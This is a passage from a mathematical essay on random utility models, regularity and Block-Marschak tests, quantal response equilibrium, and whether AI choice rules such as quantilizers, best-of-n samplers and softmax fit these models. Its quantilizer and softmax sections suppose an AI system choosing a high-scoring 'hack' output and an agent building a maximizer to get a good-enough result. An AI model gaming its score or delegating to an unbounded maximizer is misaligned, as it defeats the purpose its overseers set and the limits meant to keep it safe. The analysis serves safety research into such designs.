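For more options, Samuel Fiorini's 2004 proof, set out in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026), treats the sums as flows through a network. The network has a junction for every set of options, from the empty set to the full one, and each pipe adds one option to a set. The pipe that adds *x* to form the set *D* carries the Block-Marschak sum for *x* and *D*. One unit of flow enters at the empty set, and at every junction between the empty and full sets, the flow out equals the flow in. Each route from the empty set to the full one adds the options one at a time, from worst to best, so it represents a ranking. If no flow is negative, the unit of flow can be divided among the routes, and each route's share is the probability of that ranking.

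Regularity is enough with three options, since the three-option proof used nothing else, but it isn't enough with four. Suppose an agent chooses evenly from every menu of two or three options, but from the full menu of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* it takes *a* 10% of the time and each of the others 30%. Adding an option always makes the existing ones less likely, so regularity holds. If a random utility model represented these choices, *a* would be the best of *a*, *b* and *c* on a third of occasions, and the best of *a*, *b* and *d* on a third. Both thirds fall within the half of occasions on which *a* beats *b*, so they must overlap on at least a sixth of all occasions. Where they overlap, *a* is the best of all four, so the agent would choose it from the full menu at least 16.7% of the time rather than 10%. The Block-Marschak sum for *a* on the menu of *a* and *b* is 0.5 − 0.333 − 0.333 + 0.1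 = −0.067.

The number of inequalities grows quickly, from 12 for three options and 32 for four to 5,120 for ten. Experimenters seldom observe every menu either. Behavior on an incomplete collection of menus fits the model if there is some way to fill in the missing probabilities so that all the inequalities hold. Deciding whether there is one is NP-hard in general. One standard statistical test on a data set with 25 options took 57 hours with earlier methods, and Chang and colleagues reduced this to about 25 minutes. (They also ran their test on two language models, both of which failed it.)

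### Cycles that fit and cycles that don't

Choices from pairs are sometimes enough to rule the model out. Suppose an agent picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, each 90% of the time. A single ranking can contain at most two of these three preferences. For example, a ranking that puts *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* must also put *a* above *c*. A lottery over rankings therefore contains at most two of them on average, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2, but here they add up to 2.7.

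Applying regularity to the full menu leads to the same conclusion, even if the agent has never faced that menu. The agent picks *a* over *c* only 10% of the time, so it can pick *a* from all three at most 10% of the time. The same limit applies to *b*, because the agent rarely picks it over *a*, and to *c*, because the agent rarely picks it over *b*. These probabilities add up to at most 30%, so the agent would have to choose nothing at least 70% of the time.

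A random utility model can represent weaker cycles. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example in which an agent chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*, each with probability two thirds. An even mix of the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* produces these probabilities. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which three voters with consistent rankings can produce majorities that form a cycle. Similarly, a single agent's most frequent choices can form a cycle even though it follows a consistent ranking on every occasion.

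Conversely, an agent's typical choices can contain no cycle and still fit no random utility model. In another of Si's examples, *a* is chosen over *b* 90% of the time, *b* over *c* 90% and *a* over *c* 60%. In a random utility model, *a* would have to rank above *b* and *b* above *c* on at least 80% of occasions. On all of those *a* would also rank above *c*, so 60% is too low.

Si also reports snack choices from an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018. Pooled over all subjects, KitKat was chosen over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. Softmax multiplies the odds from the first two pairs to predict the third, which gives 88% instead of the observed 61%. A random utility model fits all three percentages exactly if choosers have these rankings: 58% rank KitKat first and fruit last, 23% rank fruit first and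 M&M's last, 16% rank fruit first and KitKat last, and 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because a lottery over six rankings can match many combinations of three percentages.

### Different maximizers, same choices

When behavior fits a random utility model, and we observe every menu that can be formed from three options, we can work out how often the agent has each ranking, because each regularity difference is the probability of one ranking. With four options, even choices from every menu generally don't determine these probabilities.

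One agent follows the ranking *abcd* half the time and *badc* the other half. A second agent follows *abdc* half the time and *bacd* the other half. If a menu contains both *a* and *b*, each agent chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability. If it contains only one of them, both agents choose it. If it contains only *c* and *d*, each agent chooses between them with equal probability. The two agents therefore have the same choice probabilities on every menu, even though they have no ranking in common.

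The two agents differ in which preferences they hold at the same time. The first prefers *c* to *d* exactly when it prefers *a* to *b*, and the second prefers *c* to *d* exactly when it prefers *b* to *a*. To see this difference, an observer would have to watch two choices made under the same draw of the shocks, but choice probabilities record only one choice per draw.

Counting also shows that choice probabilities don't determine the lottery over rankings. Four options have 24 rankings, so a lottery over them has 23 numbers that can vary freely, while the choice probabilities on all the menus have only 17. This is true even of softmax behavior. With four equal utilities and independent Gumbel shocks, every ranking has probability 1/24. An agent that never follows *abcd* or *badc*, follows *abdc* and *bacd* with probability 1/12 each, and follows the other rankings as often as before would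 have the same choice probabilities on every menu. The Gumbel derivation picks one of the many possible lotteries by assuming that the shocks are independent.

Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, traces the classic example of this problem to Peter Fishburn in 1998 and lists several ways to avoid it. Christopher Turansick determined in 2022 which choice probabilities can come from only one lottery over preferences. Other economists restrict the preferences the agent may have. The best-known result of this kind, by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2006), applies when the options are gambles and every realized utility follows the expected-utility formula.

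A simple example shows how gambles help identify the distribution of utilities. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, with the utility of $0 fixed at 0 and that of $100 at 1. Only the utility of $50 can then vary from one occasion to the next. An agent choosing between $50 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise takes the $50 whenever the utility of $50 exceeds 0.7. How often it does so therefore gives the probability that this utility exceeds 0.7, and repeating the choice with other probabilities in the gamble gives the whole distribution. Lin shows that the distribution is still unique under one common departure from expected utility, in which the agent gives extra weight to disappointing outcomes. Under another departure, weighted expected utility, uniqueness holds with three prizes but fails with four or more.

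### When the utilities are known in advance

The recipe with logarithms let the modeler choose the utilities. In laboratory experiments the researcher sets the payoffs, but a dispute in game theory shows that this alone does little to limit the behavior a random utility model can fit.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, but experimental subjects often depart from it. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium*, which adds a random shock to the expected payoff of each action. Each player takes the action with the highest total and has correct expectations about how the others behave. With Gumbel shocks, all players follow softmax. The model fitted data from auctions, bargaining and many other games so well that Colin Camerer and two coauthors suggested in 2004 that it should replace Nash equilibrium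 as the standard benchmark.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, examined how much a good fit proves. They showed that for any finite game, and any behavior that gives every action a positive probability, some distribution of shocks makes that behavior a quantal response equilibrium. The shocks can be independent with mean zero, or they can all have the same distribution if they are allowed to be correlated. The proof also covers a single agent choosing from one menu.

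Suppose the payoffs of *a*, *b* and *c* are 2, 1 and 0, but the agent takes *a* only 10% of the time, *b* 30% and *c*, the worst option, 60%. In the construction with independent shocks, *a* and *b* each get either a large gain or a moderate loss:

| Option | Payoff | Shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | +36 with probability 0.1, otherwise −4 | 38 or −2 |
| *b* | 1 | +4 with probability 1/3, otherwise −2 | 5 or −1 |
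| *c* | 0 | none | 0 |

Each shock averages zero. If *a* has its gain, *a* is chosen regardless of *b*'s shock. If only *b* has its gain, *b* is chosen, with probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. In the remaining 60% of cases, both totals are below zero and *c* is chosen. The general proof works down a list of any length in the same way, and it can replace the fixed values with narrow bell curves without changing the choice probabilities. In a game, the observed behavior of the other players determines each action's expected payoff, so the construction applies to one player at a time.

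The construction with identical distributions relies on correlation between the shocks. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a simple example in which the agent chooses between options that pay 1 and 2, and takes the worse one 90% of the time. The better option's shock is spread evenly over the range 0 to 20. The worse option's shock is the same number plus 2, minus 20 if the sum exceeds 20, so it is also spread evenly over that range. (Subtracting 10 from each shock makes them average zero.) In 90% of draws, the worse option's shock is 2 higher than the better one's, which more than makes up for its paying 1 less.

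So we can't infer anything about payoffs from choice frequencies on one menu unless we assume more about the shocks than independence alone or identical distributions alone. If the shocks are both independent and identically distributed, an option with a higher payoff must be chosen more often. Softmax restricts behavior further, but how far depends on the game. Haile and colleagues point to a game with three actions per player in which softmax predicts almost no play of one action but allows nearly any split between the other two, provided a particular one is played at least as often as the other.

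Haile and colleagues write that their result "implies no critique" of quantal response equilibrium. They object to judging it by its fit to one game at a time, often with a new temperature for each version of the game. Studies that kept the distribution of shocks fixed across games have had mixed results. One study of the "traveler's dilemma" explained the effect of changing the payoffs with a single distribution. But a study of auctions rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer's group found that it predicted poorly from one game to the next.

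Goeree and colleagues accepted the result but denied that it leaves the model without empirical content. They took it to show that researchers need economically sensible assumptions about the shocks before they can draw conclusions from a good fit. They proposed restricting behavior directly. In a *regular* quantal response equilibrium, every action has a positive probability, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, raising an action's expected payoff makes it more likely, and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones. This last requirement rules out both constructions.

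They used a version of matching pennies to test what these four axioms exclude. One player, Row, chooses up or down and wins if the other player, Column, makes the matching choice of left or right. A match normally pays Row 1, but up and left together pays 9. In the Nash equilibrium, Row chooses up half the time, whatever the size of the prize. The axioms require Row to choose up at least half the time, and Column to choose left between a sixth and half of the time. These limits allow one sixth of all possible combinations of the two players' probabilities. The axioms also imply that Row chooses up more often as the prize rises, and experiments have found this effect.

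A random utility model satisfies the axioms if its shocks are *interchangeable*, meaning that swapping them between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and if they can take any value. Less symmetric shocks can fail without looking rigged. Let three options pay 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal shocks whose variance is 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others. The first option then wins about a quarter of the time and the second almost never, although the second pays more. (Goeree and colleagues put the first option's share at about one half, but a normal shock with variance 10 exceeds 2 only 26% of the time.)

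The axioms also allow rules that no random utility model with a fixed distribution of additive shocks can produce. In one example, raising the third option's payoff can make the agent more likely to take the first. So an agent can choose better options more often without maximizing a randomly shocked utility, and vice versa.

Haile and colleagues answered that part of this comparison rests on an unstated assumption, that the shocks have the same distribution in every game. Without it, the original theorem applies to each game separately, and the restrictions that Goeree and colleagues derived on how random utility behavior changes from one game to another no longer hold. The oldest test that Haile and colleagues recommend is to remove some of a player's actions, keep the expected payoffs of the rest unchanged, and check the Block-Marschak inequalities. The test allows shocks of any distribution,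 including correlated ones, as long as removing an action doesn't change the joint distribution of the remaining shocks.

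## Do quantilizers, satisficers and best-of-n samplers also maximize a random utility?

We can also test the randomized rules proposed for AI systems by removing options from a menu and checking the remaining choice probabilities. Each rule is a formula, so we can calculate these probabilities without running an experiment.

Suppose there are four options, ranked *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* from best to worst, and a base distribution that gives equal probability to every option on the menu. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also defines several of these rules as functions of the menu and the utilities, to show that they all tend to keep options open.

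### The quantilizer

When *q* is 1/2, the quantilizer draws from the top half of the base distribution. If the menu contains only *a* and *b*, each with half of the base probability, the top half is all *a*, so the quantilizer never takes *b*. Adding *c* and *d* to the menu reduces each option's share of the base to a quarter. The top half then consists of *a* and *b*, so the quantilizer takes *b* half the time.

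Adding two options that the quantilizer never takes raises the probability that it chooses *b* from 0 to 1/2. This violates regularity, so no random utility model fits both menus, however its shocks are distributed or correlated.

Other values of *q* fail as well. At *q* = 0.9 on a menu of nine options, the worst option is chosen 1.2% of the time. Adding an even worse tenth option raises that to 11.1%. With enough options, every *q* strictly between 0 and 1 produces such a violation. The two extremes pass, since *q* = 1 is a plain draw from the base distribution and a *q* close to zero always gives the best option.

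An even base distribution exaggerates the effect. If the base is how often a human would take each action, silly actions have little weight, so adding them changes little. Suppose *a* and *b* each have 45% of the base, and *c* and *d* each have 5%. At *q* = 1/2, the quantilizer never takes *b* from the menu of *a* and *b*, but takes it 10% of the time from the full menu.

The violation matters in practice because an operator who deletes *c* and *d* for being plainly bad turns this quantilizer into a maximizer, even though it never chose either of them. If *a* is a hack that happens to score well, deleting them removes the protection the quantilizer was meant to provide.

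### Best of n

A *best-of-n sampler* draws *n* options from the base distribution and takes the best one. With language models, people generate several answers and keep the one that a separate scoring model rates highest.

Suppose the sampler makes two draws, with repeats allowed. From *a* and *b*, it takes *b* only if both draws give *b*, which has probability 1/4. From all four options, it takes *b* if neither draw gives *a* and at least one gives *b*, which has probability 9/16 − 4/16 = 5/16. This is more than 1/4, so regularity fails again. If the sampler may not draw the same option twice, the failure is larger, because the probability of *b* rises from 0 on the menu of two to 1/3 on the menu of four.

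More draws make *b* rarer, but adding *c* to the menu still raises *b*'s probability. With ten draws, that probability rises from about 0.1% against *a* alone to 1.7%.

This happens because the sampler spreads a fixed number of draws over the menu. With two draws, *a* is drawn at least once 3/4 of the time from the menu of two, but only 7/16 of the time from the menu of four. When *a* isn't drawn, *b* can be chosen.

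A similar rule without this feature is consistent with a random utility model. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, study an agent that notices each option with a fixed probability and takes the best one it has noticed, or nothing if it notices none. If every option has a 1/2 chance of being noticed, the agent takes *b* when it notices *b* and misses *a*, which happens 1/4 of the time whether or not *c* and *d* are available. A random utility model can reproduce this by giving each unnoticed option a shock so low that it cannot be chosen.

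### Rules that pass

The table compares how often five rules choose *b* as the menu grows. The softmax row uses utilities of 2, 1, 0 and −1 at temperature 1.

| Rule | From *a*, *b* | From *a*, *b*, *c* | From all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 1/2 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Best of two draws | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| Softmax | 0.269 | 0.245 | 0.237 |
| Satisficer content with *a* or *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
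| Best option, but a uniform draw 10% of the time | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.025 |

With four or more options, regularity doesn't guarantee that a rule fits a random utility model, so a column of numbers that never rise doesn't prove that it does. But we can write down a random utility model for each of the last three rules.

The last and simplest rule is called *epsilon-greedy* in reinforcement learning. With probability 0.9 the agent follows the ranking *abcd*, and with probability 0.1 it follows one of the 24 possible rankings, drawn at random. This lottery over rankings gives the right probabilities on every menu.

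Softmax passes by construction, and it still passes if we add a base distribution. Give each option a fixed positive weight $w_i$ and let the agent choose in proportion to $w_i \exp(u_i/T)$. Since

$$w_i \exp(u_i/T) = \exp\left(\frac{u_i + T\log w_i}{T}\right)$$

this is ordinary softmax with systematic utility $u_i + T\log w_i$. Renormalizing the weights to the menu multiplies all of them by the same number, which cancels.

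This variant also fixes softmax's weakness on the three outputs with base probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, where the rare output was a hack with the top score. At a temperature of 0.1, the hack's rarity lowers its effective score from 0.64 to 0.32 relative to the common outputs. The agent then produces the hack about 4% of the time instead of 49%, and average acceptability rises from 0.62 to 0.82.

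The word "satisficer" covers several rules. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955, describing an agent that looks through its options until it finds one that is good enough. *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a traveler buying a book before a flight. The traveler looks at one book after another and buys the first that is funny, well reviewed and long enough to last the journey. If no book qualifies, the traveler goes back for the best one. The standard is fixed, and only the search order is random.

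Suppose *a* and *b* are good enough, *c* and *d* are not, and every search order is equally likely. The agent picks *a* and *b* equally often when both are available, picks the available one if only one is, and picks *c* when the menu is just *c* and *d*. An agent that follows the ranking *abcd* half the time and *bacd* the other half has the same choice probabilities. More generally, Aguiar and colleagues prove that if the distribution of search orders doesn't depend on the menu, a satisficer's choices always fit a random utility model. If the distribution can vary freely with the menu, satisficing can match any choice probabilities, just as shocks can when their distribution varies with the menu.

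They also prove a converse. If we reinterpret the rankings in any random utility model as search orders, an agent that finds every option good enough and takes the first one it comes across has exactly the same choice probabilities. So we can't tell from choice probabilities alone whether an agent takes the best option by a standard that changes from one occasion to the next, or accepts any option and searches in a random order.

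A satisficer with a relative standard does not maximize a random utility, because adding an option can raise the probability that it chooses another. Suppose it chooses uniformly at random among the options whose utility is within 1 of the best available, and the utilities are 2 for *a*, 1 for *b*, 0.2 for *c* and 0.1 for *d*. When only *b*, *c* and *d* are available, it chooses each with probability 1/3. Adding *a* puts *c* and *d* out of range, so the probability of *b* rises to 1/2.

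Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, give an example with the same probabilities and work out when an agent that draws up a shortlist and chooses from it with equal probability obeys regularity. The agent must meet two conditions. First, an option that makes the shortlist on a large menu must stay on it when other options are removed. Second, if the shortlists for a menu and for a larger menu containing it share an option, the larger menu's shortlist must be at least as long. A fixed standard meets both conditions. The relative standard breaks the second, because its shortlist shrinks from three options to two when *a* is added. The quantilizer breaks the first, because *b* is on its shortlist when there are four options but not when there are two.

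Adding *a* helps the relative satisficer, whose average utility rises from 0.43 to 1.5. Adding *c* and *d* hurts the quantilizer, which then gets *b* half the time instead of always getting *a*. Caliari and Petri reserve the term *choice overload* for violations of regularity that can leave the agent worse off, and the quantilizer's violation is one of these.

### Changing the utilities instead of the menu

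So far the modeler could choose any systematic utilities that made the model fit. Now the utilities must be the agent's own scores, which vary while all four options stay on the menu.

If shocks with a fixed distribution are added to the scores, the size of *a*'s lead must affect the choice probabilities. Option *b* can beat *a* only if its shock exceeds *a*'s by more than the lead, and the probability of that falls toward zero as the lead grows. But the quantilizer takes *a* half the time and *b* half the time whether *a* leads by a thousandth or by a million, because it reacts only to the order of the scores. If *c* rises slightly above *b*, the probability of *c* jumps from 0 to 1/2 and stays there however much further *c* rises, even past *a*.

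Best-of-n sampling fails for the same reason. With two draws, it picks the top option 7/16 of the time, no matter how far ahead that option is. Two of the rules that passed when the menu varied also fail for this reason. The satisficer's choices don't depend on how far *a* exceeds its standard, and the epsilon-greedy agent makes its uniform draws no matter how much utility it loses by them. Only softmax, with or without base weights, passes both tests.

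Some of these failures are less serious than others. The satisficer fits the random utility model again if the modeler caps every utility at the standard, so that *a* and *b* tie and the choice between them is random. Aguiar and colleagues point out that their satisficer can be read as an optimizer of this type. The epsilon-greedy agent behaves almost like a random utility maximizer whose shocks are usually zero and occasionally very large, and we can make the fit as close as we like for leads up to any chosen limit.

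Even small leads are a problem for the quantilizer. Suppose the four scores are almost equal, so that their order only breaks ties between shocks. The quantilizer always picks one of its two top-ranked options, whichever they are. So on any draw of the shocks, at most one of the four options can have a shock so low that it would lose even if it were ranked first. But the quantilizer passes over its top-ranked option half the time, whichever option that is, so each of the four must have such a low shock on half of all draws. That makes an average of two per draw, which no distribution of shocks can produce if the maximum is one.

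### What a quantilizer does maximize

The quantilizer solves a different maximization problem. Write $B(i)$ for the base probability of option *i*. The quantilizer's choice probabilities are the ones that

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i P(i)\,u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(i) \le \frac{B(i)}{q} \text{ for every } i$$

A quantilizer gets as much expected utility as it can while choosing no option more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution would.

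This follows because moving probability from a worse option to *a* raises expected utility whenever *a* is below its limit. So the best lottery is the quantilizer's, which gives *a* as much probability as its limit allows, then does the same for *b*, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

It also explains why regularity fails. When only *a* and *b* are on the menu and *q* is 1/2, the limit on each option's probability is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so *a* can get all of it. On the full menu the limit is 0.25/0.5 = 1/2, so half of the probability has to go to *b*, up from 0. The extra options lower the limit on *a* without changing the agent's utilities.

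The guarantee on harm requires these limits. With *q* = 1/2, expected harm can be at most twice that of the base distribution. If an agent takes *a* 60% of the time, the base takes it 25% of the time, and *a* is the only harmful action, the agent's expected harm is 2.4 times that of the base. To meet the guarantee for every possible pattern of harm, the agent must keep each option within twice its base probability. MIRI reports Taylor's result that quantilizing is optimal among the strategies that meet the guarantee.

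Softmax with base weights is the solution to a related problem, in which a price replaces the limit. It maximizes

$$\sum_i P(i)\,u_i \;-\; T\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{B(i)}$$

where the second sum, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far the agent has moved from the base distribution. (Developers often train language models on human feedback with a penalty of this form, to keep them close to the original model.) A high enough score can always pay the price. On the three outputs, the quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 and the weighted softmax agent at temperature 0.1 both produce the hack about 4% of the time. But let the hack's score be 2 instead of 0.64. The quantilizer still produces it 4% of the time, and the softmax agent now produces it more than 99.99% of the time.

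The same is true of any fixed distribution of additive shocks. As an option's lead grows, its probability approaches 1 and eventually exceeds any limit below 1. A random utility maximizer with such shocks therefore can't provide the quantilizer's guarantee for every possible set of scores. The quantilizer can provide it only because its probabilities don't depend on the size of the lead, which is also why it fails the test with varying utilities.

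The limit also applies to handing the job to another agent. MIRI objects that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer is a very effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer could do the same, but its base distribution limits how likely this is. If the humans it imitates would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most one time in ten thousand.

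### What counts as the menu

Every violation of regularity involves at least two menus. If the quantilizer faces only the menu of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with the same scores every time, it doesn't violate regularity, and an even mix of the rankings *abcd* and *bacd* reproduces its choices.

Whether the menu varies depends partly on how one describes the agent. When a best-of-n sampler answers one prompt many times, its menu is always every text that the language model could write. A filter that blocks some of those texts before the draws gives it a smaller menu. An engineer could instead describe the filter as lowering the blocked texts' scores, which would keep the menu fixed. But that describes a different rule, because a sampler that can still draw the blocked texts may use some of its *n* draws on them, leaving fewer for the others.

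A quantilizer's designer can also keep the base distribution fixed when options disappear, instead of renormalizing it. With *q* = 1/2 and four equally likely options, each option's probability is then capped at 1/2, so from any menu of two or more the agent splits its choices evenly between the best two options. Regularity holds, because adding an option to the menu never raises another option's probability. But no random utility model fits the rule. The agent takes *c* half the time from each of three menus: {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *c*, *d*} and {*b*, *c*, *d*}. So whenever *c* ranks above *d*, it must also rank above *a* and above *b*. That would make *c* the best of all four half the time, but the agent never takes *c* from the full menu.

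Sequences of choices raise the same issue. Suppose the agent chooses from the four options twice in a row. If it quantilizes each choice separately with *q* = 1/2, it takes *a* both times with probability 1/4, which is four times the base probability of 1/16. If it instead quantilizes once over the sixteen possible plans, with the same *q*, no plan can have probability above 1/8, so the agent behaves differently and the guarantee is twice as strong. A softmax agent gives each plan the same probability either way if the plan's utility is the sum of the utilities of its two choices, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

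## Are the shocks part of what the agent wants, or errors?

Softmax behaves like maximizing utility plus random shocks, even when the available options or their scores change. This answers the objection that softmax is a dominated policy only if the shocks are part of what the agent wants. If the shocks are errors, an agent that always picks the option with the highest sum of utility and shock is maximizing something other than what it wants.

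On the *preference reading*, the shocks are wants that the observer can't see. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) attributes all of the randomness to the observer's ignorance. The agent knows its realized utility and takes the best option, while the observer sees only which option it took. McFadden interprets the shocks the same way. A commuter who usually drives may take the bus on a day when they want to read, and they would stand by that choice afterward.

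On the *error reading*, only the systematic utility counts, and the shocks are misjudgments the agent would disown. Thurstone's listener who reports the wrong tone does so by mistake, not from a passing taste for that tone. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) read softmax this way in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*. They imagine someone who picks one of several QR codes and receives a euro for each black square in it. Each code has 441 squares and there is no time to count them, so the person might check four squares in each code and go by those. The person wants the code with the most black squares all along, but often picks another.

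*Deliberately Stochastic* (2018) places most theories of random choice in one of these two classes and adds a third possibility, that the agent randomizes on purpose.

### The verdict on domination

We can compare the agent with utilities 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1 to an agent that has the same shocks but always chooses *a*.

On the preference reading, the softmax agent dominates the agent that always takes *a*, since it does at least as well in every draw. Both take *a* in 66.5% of draws. In the other 33.5%, the softmax agent takes an option whose realized utility is higher than *a*'s, by 1.22 on average. Over all draws, the softmax agent averages 2.41, the log-sum value, and the other agent averages 2.

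On the error reading, the original charge stands, and the softmax agent averages 1.575 against 2.

The shocks could also be partly taste and partly error. If a fixed fraction of each shock counts as taste, the softmax agent averages 1.575 plus that fraction of 0.83, which exceeds 2 when the fraction is above about 0.51. The fraction doesn't affect the agent's choices, so we can't infer it from choice probabilities.

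### Which reading fits a random number generator?

In one respect, McFadden's version fits a program that uses the Gumbel-max trick, because the program's choices look random only to an observer who doesn't know the state of the random number generator.

But the shocks have nothing to do with the options. In the fourth draw from π, the program took *c* because it happened to assign the digits 884 to *c*. If the list had run *c*, *b*, *a*, those digits would have gone to *a*, which would have had the highest total, 4.09. The digits give the agent no reason to take *c*, unlike a wish to read, which is a reason to take the bus. Counting such shocks as benefits would also imply that listing every option twice makes the agent better off, because it raises the log-sum value from 2.41 to 3.10, even though the agent has nothing new to choose from.

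Frick and colleagues similarly distinguish shocks to what an agent consumes from shocks to its actions. Economists often use shocks to actions in statistical work on decisions over time because they are convenient. But Frick and colleagues show that these shocks can make an agent decide as early as possible more often than not, even when it would lose nothing by waiting and could get better information. A sampler's shocks are shocks to actions, since the generator attaches a number to each action regardless of where the action leads.

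Thurstone's version doesn't fit well either, because the program reads its scores exactly as they are stored, and more time would not bring its choices closer to *a*. If the program samples directly from the softmax probabilities, it also doesn't compute or gain anything that corresponds to 2.41.

The sampler's randomness looks most like deliberate randomization, because somebody chose a temperature above zero. But that choice may serve the designer's or user's purpose rather than the program's.

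### Softmax without shocks

Deliberate randomization can produce exactly the same formula. An agent that has no shocks but values entropy, the spread of its lottery, at a rate of *T* per unit picks the probabilities that

$$\text{maximize } \sum_i P(i)\,u_i - T\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)$$

Moving a little probability from option *j* to option *i* changes this sum at the rate

$$\big[u_i - T\log P(i)\big] - \big[u_j - T\log P(j)\big]$$

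At the best lottery, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't help, so $u_i - T\log P(i)$ must equal the same number *K* for every option. Then $P(i) = \exp((u_i-K)/T)$, and since the probabilities add up to 1, this is softmax and *K* is the log-sum value. No option has probability zero, because entropy increases at an unlimited rate when an unused option first gets some probability.

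In the example, each option's utility gets a bonus of minus the logarithm of its probability. The totals are 2 + 0.41 for *a*, 1 + 1.41 for *b* and 0 + 2.41 for *c*, which all equal 2.41. Each bonus equals the option's average shock when the shocked agent chooses it.

Softmax is this agent's best lottery, so the domination objection fails again, but for a different reason. On this account, *c* is never the best option, even for a moment. The agent gives it a 9% chance because it prefers the lottery to any single option in it, which is a preference an expected-utility maximizer can't have.

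Entropy can represent something other than a liking for randomness. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2014) studies the general model, called *perturbed utility*, in which the agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty that depends on the probabilities it picks. The paper offers several interpretations of this model, including a real liking for randomness, for which it cites experiments on human subjects.

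Another interpretation is that the agent is cautious. It doesn't know its true utilities and behaves as if an opponent, "Nature", will set an unknown bonus for each option after seeing the agent's probabilities. Nature wants the agent to do badly but incurs a penalty for making a bonus small, so it leaves larger bonuses on the options that the agent is less likely to take. With the penalty function that yields softmax, Nature's best reply at temperature 1 is to give each option a bonus of minus the logarithm of its probability. These are the same 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. An agent that always chose *a* would get no bonus and would have reason to regret passing up the other options, so it protects itself by randomizing.

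A third interpretation is that precision takes effort. Drawing evenly from the menu takes none, and the agent needs more effort the further it moves from an even draw toward certainty. On this view, taking *c* is a mistake, but preventing it would take more effort than it is worth. The error reading therefore makes softmax a dominated policy only if the agent could have avoided the errors without effort.

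### Every distribution of shocks has a lottery behind it

The match between shocks and a taste for spread extends beyond softmax. In *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove that it holds for any additive shocks that can take any value and whose distribution is smooth enough and does not depend on the utilities. For each such distribution, there is a fixed bonus for lotteries such that an agent maximizing expected utility plus the bonus has the same choice probabilities as the shocked agent, whatever the utilities are.

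The bonus for a given lottery is the average shock of the option the shocked agent chooses when its utilities are such that it produces that lottery. For Gumbel shocks, this is the lottery's entropy. For example, a shocked agent produces the even lottery over three options when all three have equal utility. It then chooses the option with the largest shock. The largest of the three shocks averages 1.10, which is the entropy of the even lottery.

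So if additive shocks of this kind can explain behavior on a fixed menu, we can also explain it without shocks. The converse is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that with four or more options, no distribution of shocks reproduces the choices generated by a bonus John Harsanyi used in 1973, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Choices generated by shocks must meet a chain of requirements that choices generated by a bonus can violate. Raising the utility of *b* must make *a* less likely, raising the utility of *c* as well must weaken that effect, and so on with alternating signs, much as in the Block-Marschak inequalities.

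An agent could also choose each option with probability proportional to some smooth, increasing function of its utility. The exponential function, which gives softmax, is the only one for which either shocks or a bonus can explain the agent's choices.

Fudenberg and colleagues let the menu vary and don't assume that the analyst knows the utilities. If the cost may differ across options and menus, the model fits any choice probabilities, just as a random utility model does when its shocks may change with the menu. The model is much more restrictive when the same cost function applies to every option on every menu. Regularity must then hold, and an agent that picks *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, each more than half the time, must pick *a* over *c* at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies.

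Condorcet's cycle, in which an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, fits a random utility model but breaks this rule. Fudenberg and colleagues show that other behavior fits their model but no random utility model. Softmax choice fits both their model and a random utility model.

### Errors that are worth making

The agents so far knew their systematic utilities. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive softmax from an agent that doesn't know them and can learn about them only with effort.

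Suppose three boxes contain 2, 1 and 0, and all six arrangements are equally likely. Before choosing a box, the agent may ask any questions it likes, precise or vague, about one box or all three. Its payoff is the number in the box it chooses, minus a deduction proportional to how much the answers reduce its uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to resolve it. Let the deduction be 1 per unit of entropy. Learning for certain which box holds the 2 would mean a deduction of log 3, or 1.10, leaving 0.90. Picking any box without asking questions gives 1 on average.

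The best plan lies in between. The agent acquires 0.27 units of information, enough to choose the option worth 2 in 66.5% of cases, the one worth 1 in 24.5% and the one worth 0 in 9%. Its average payoff is 1.575 before subtracting the penalty for information and 1.31 after. The choice probabilities are the softmax probabilities, with the temperature equal to the penalty per unit of information. Matějka and McKay prove that this holds whenever the options look alike beforehand, whatever the agent believes about the range of payoffs.

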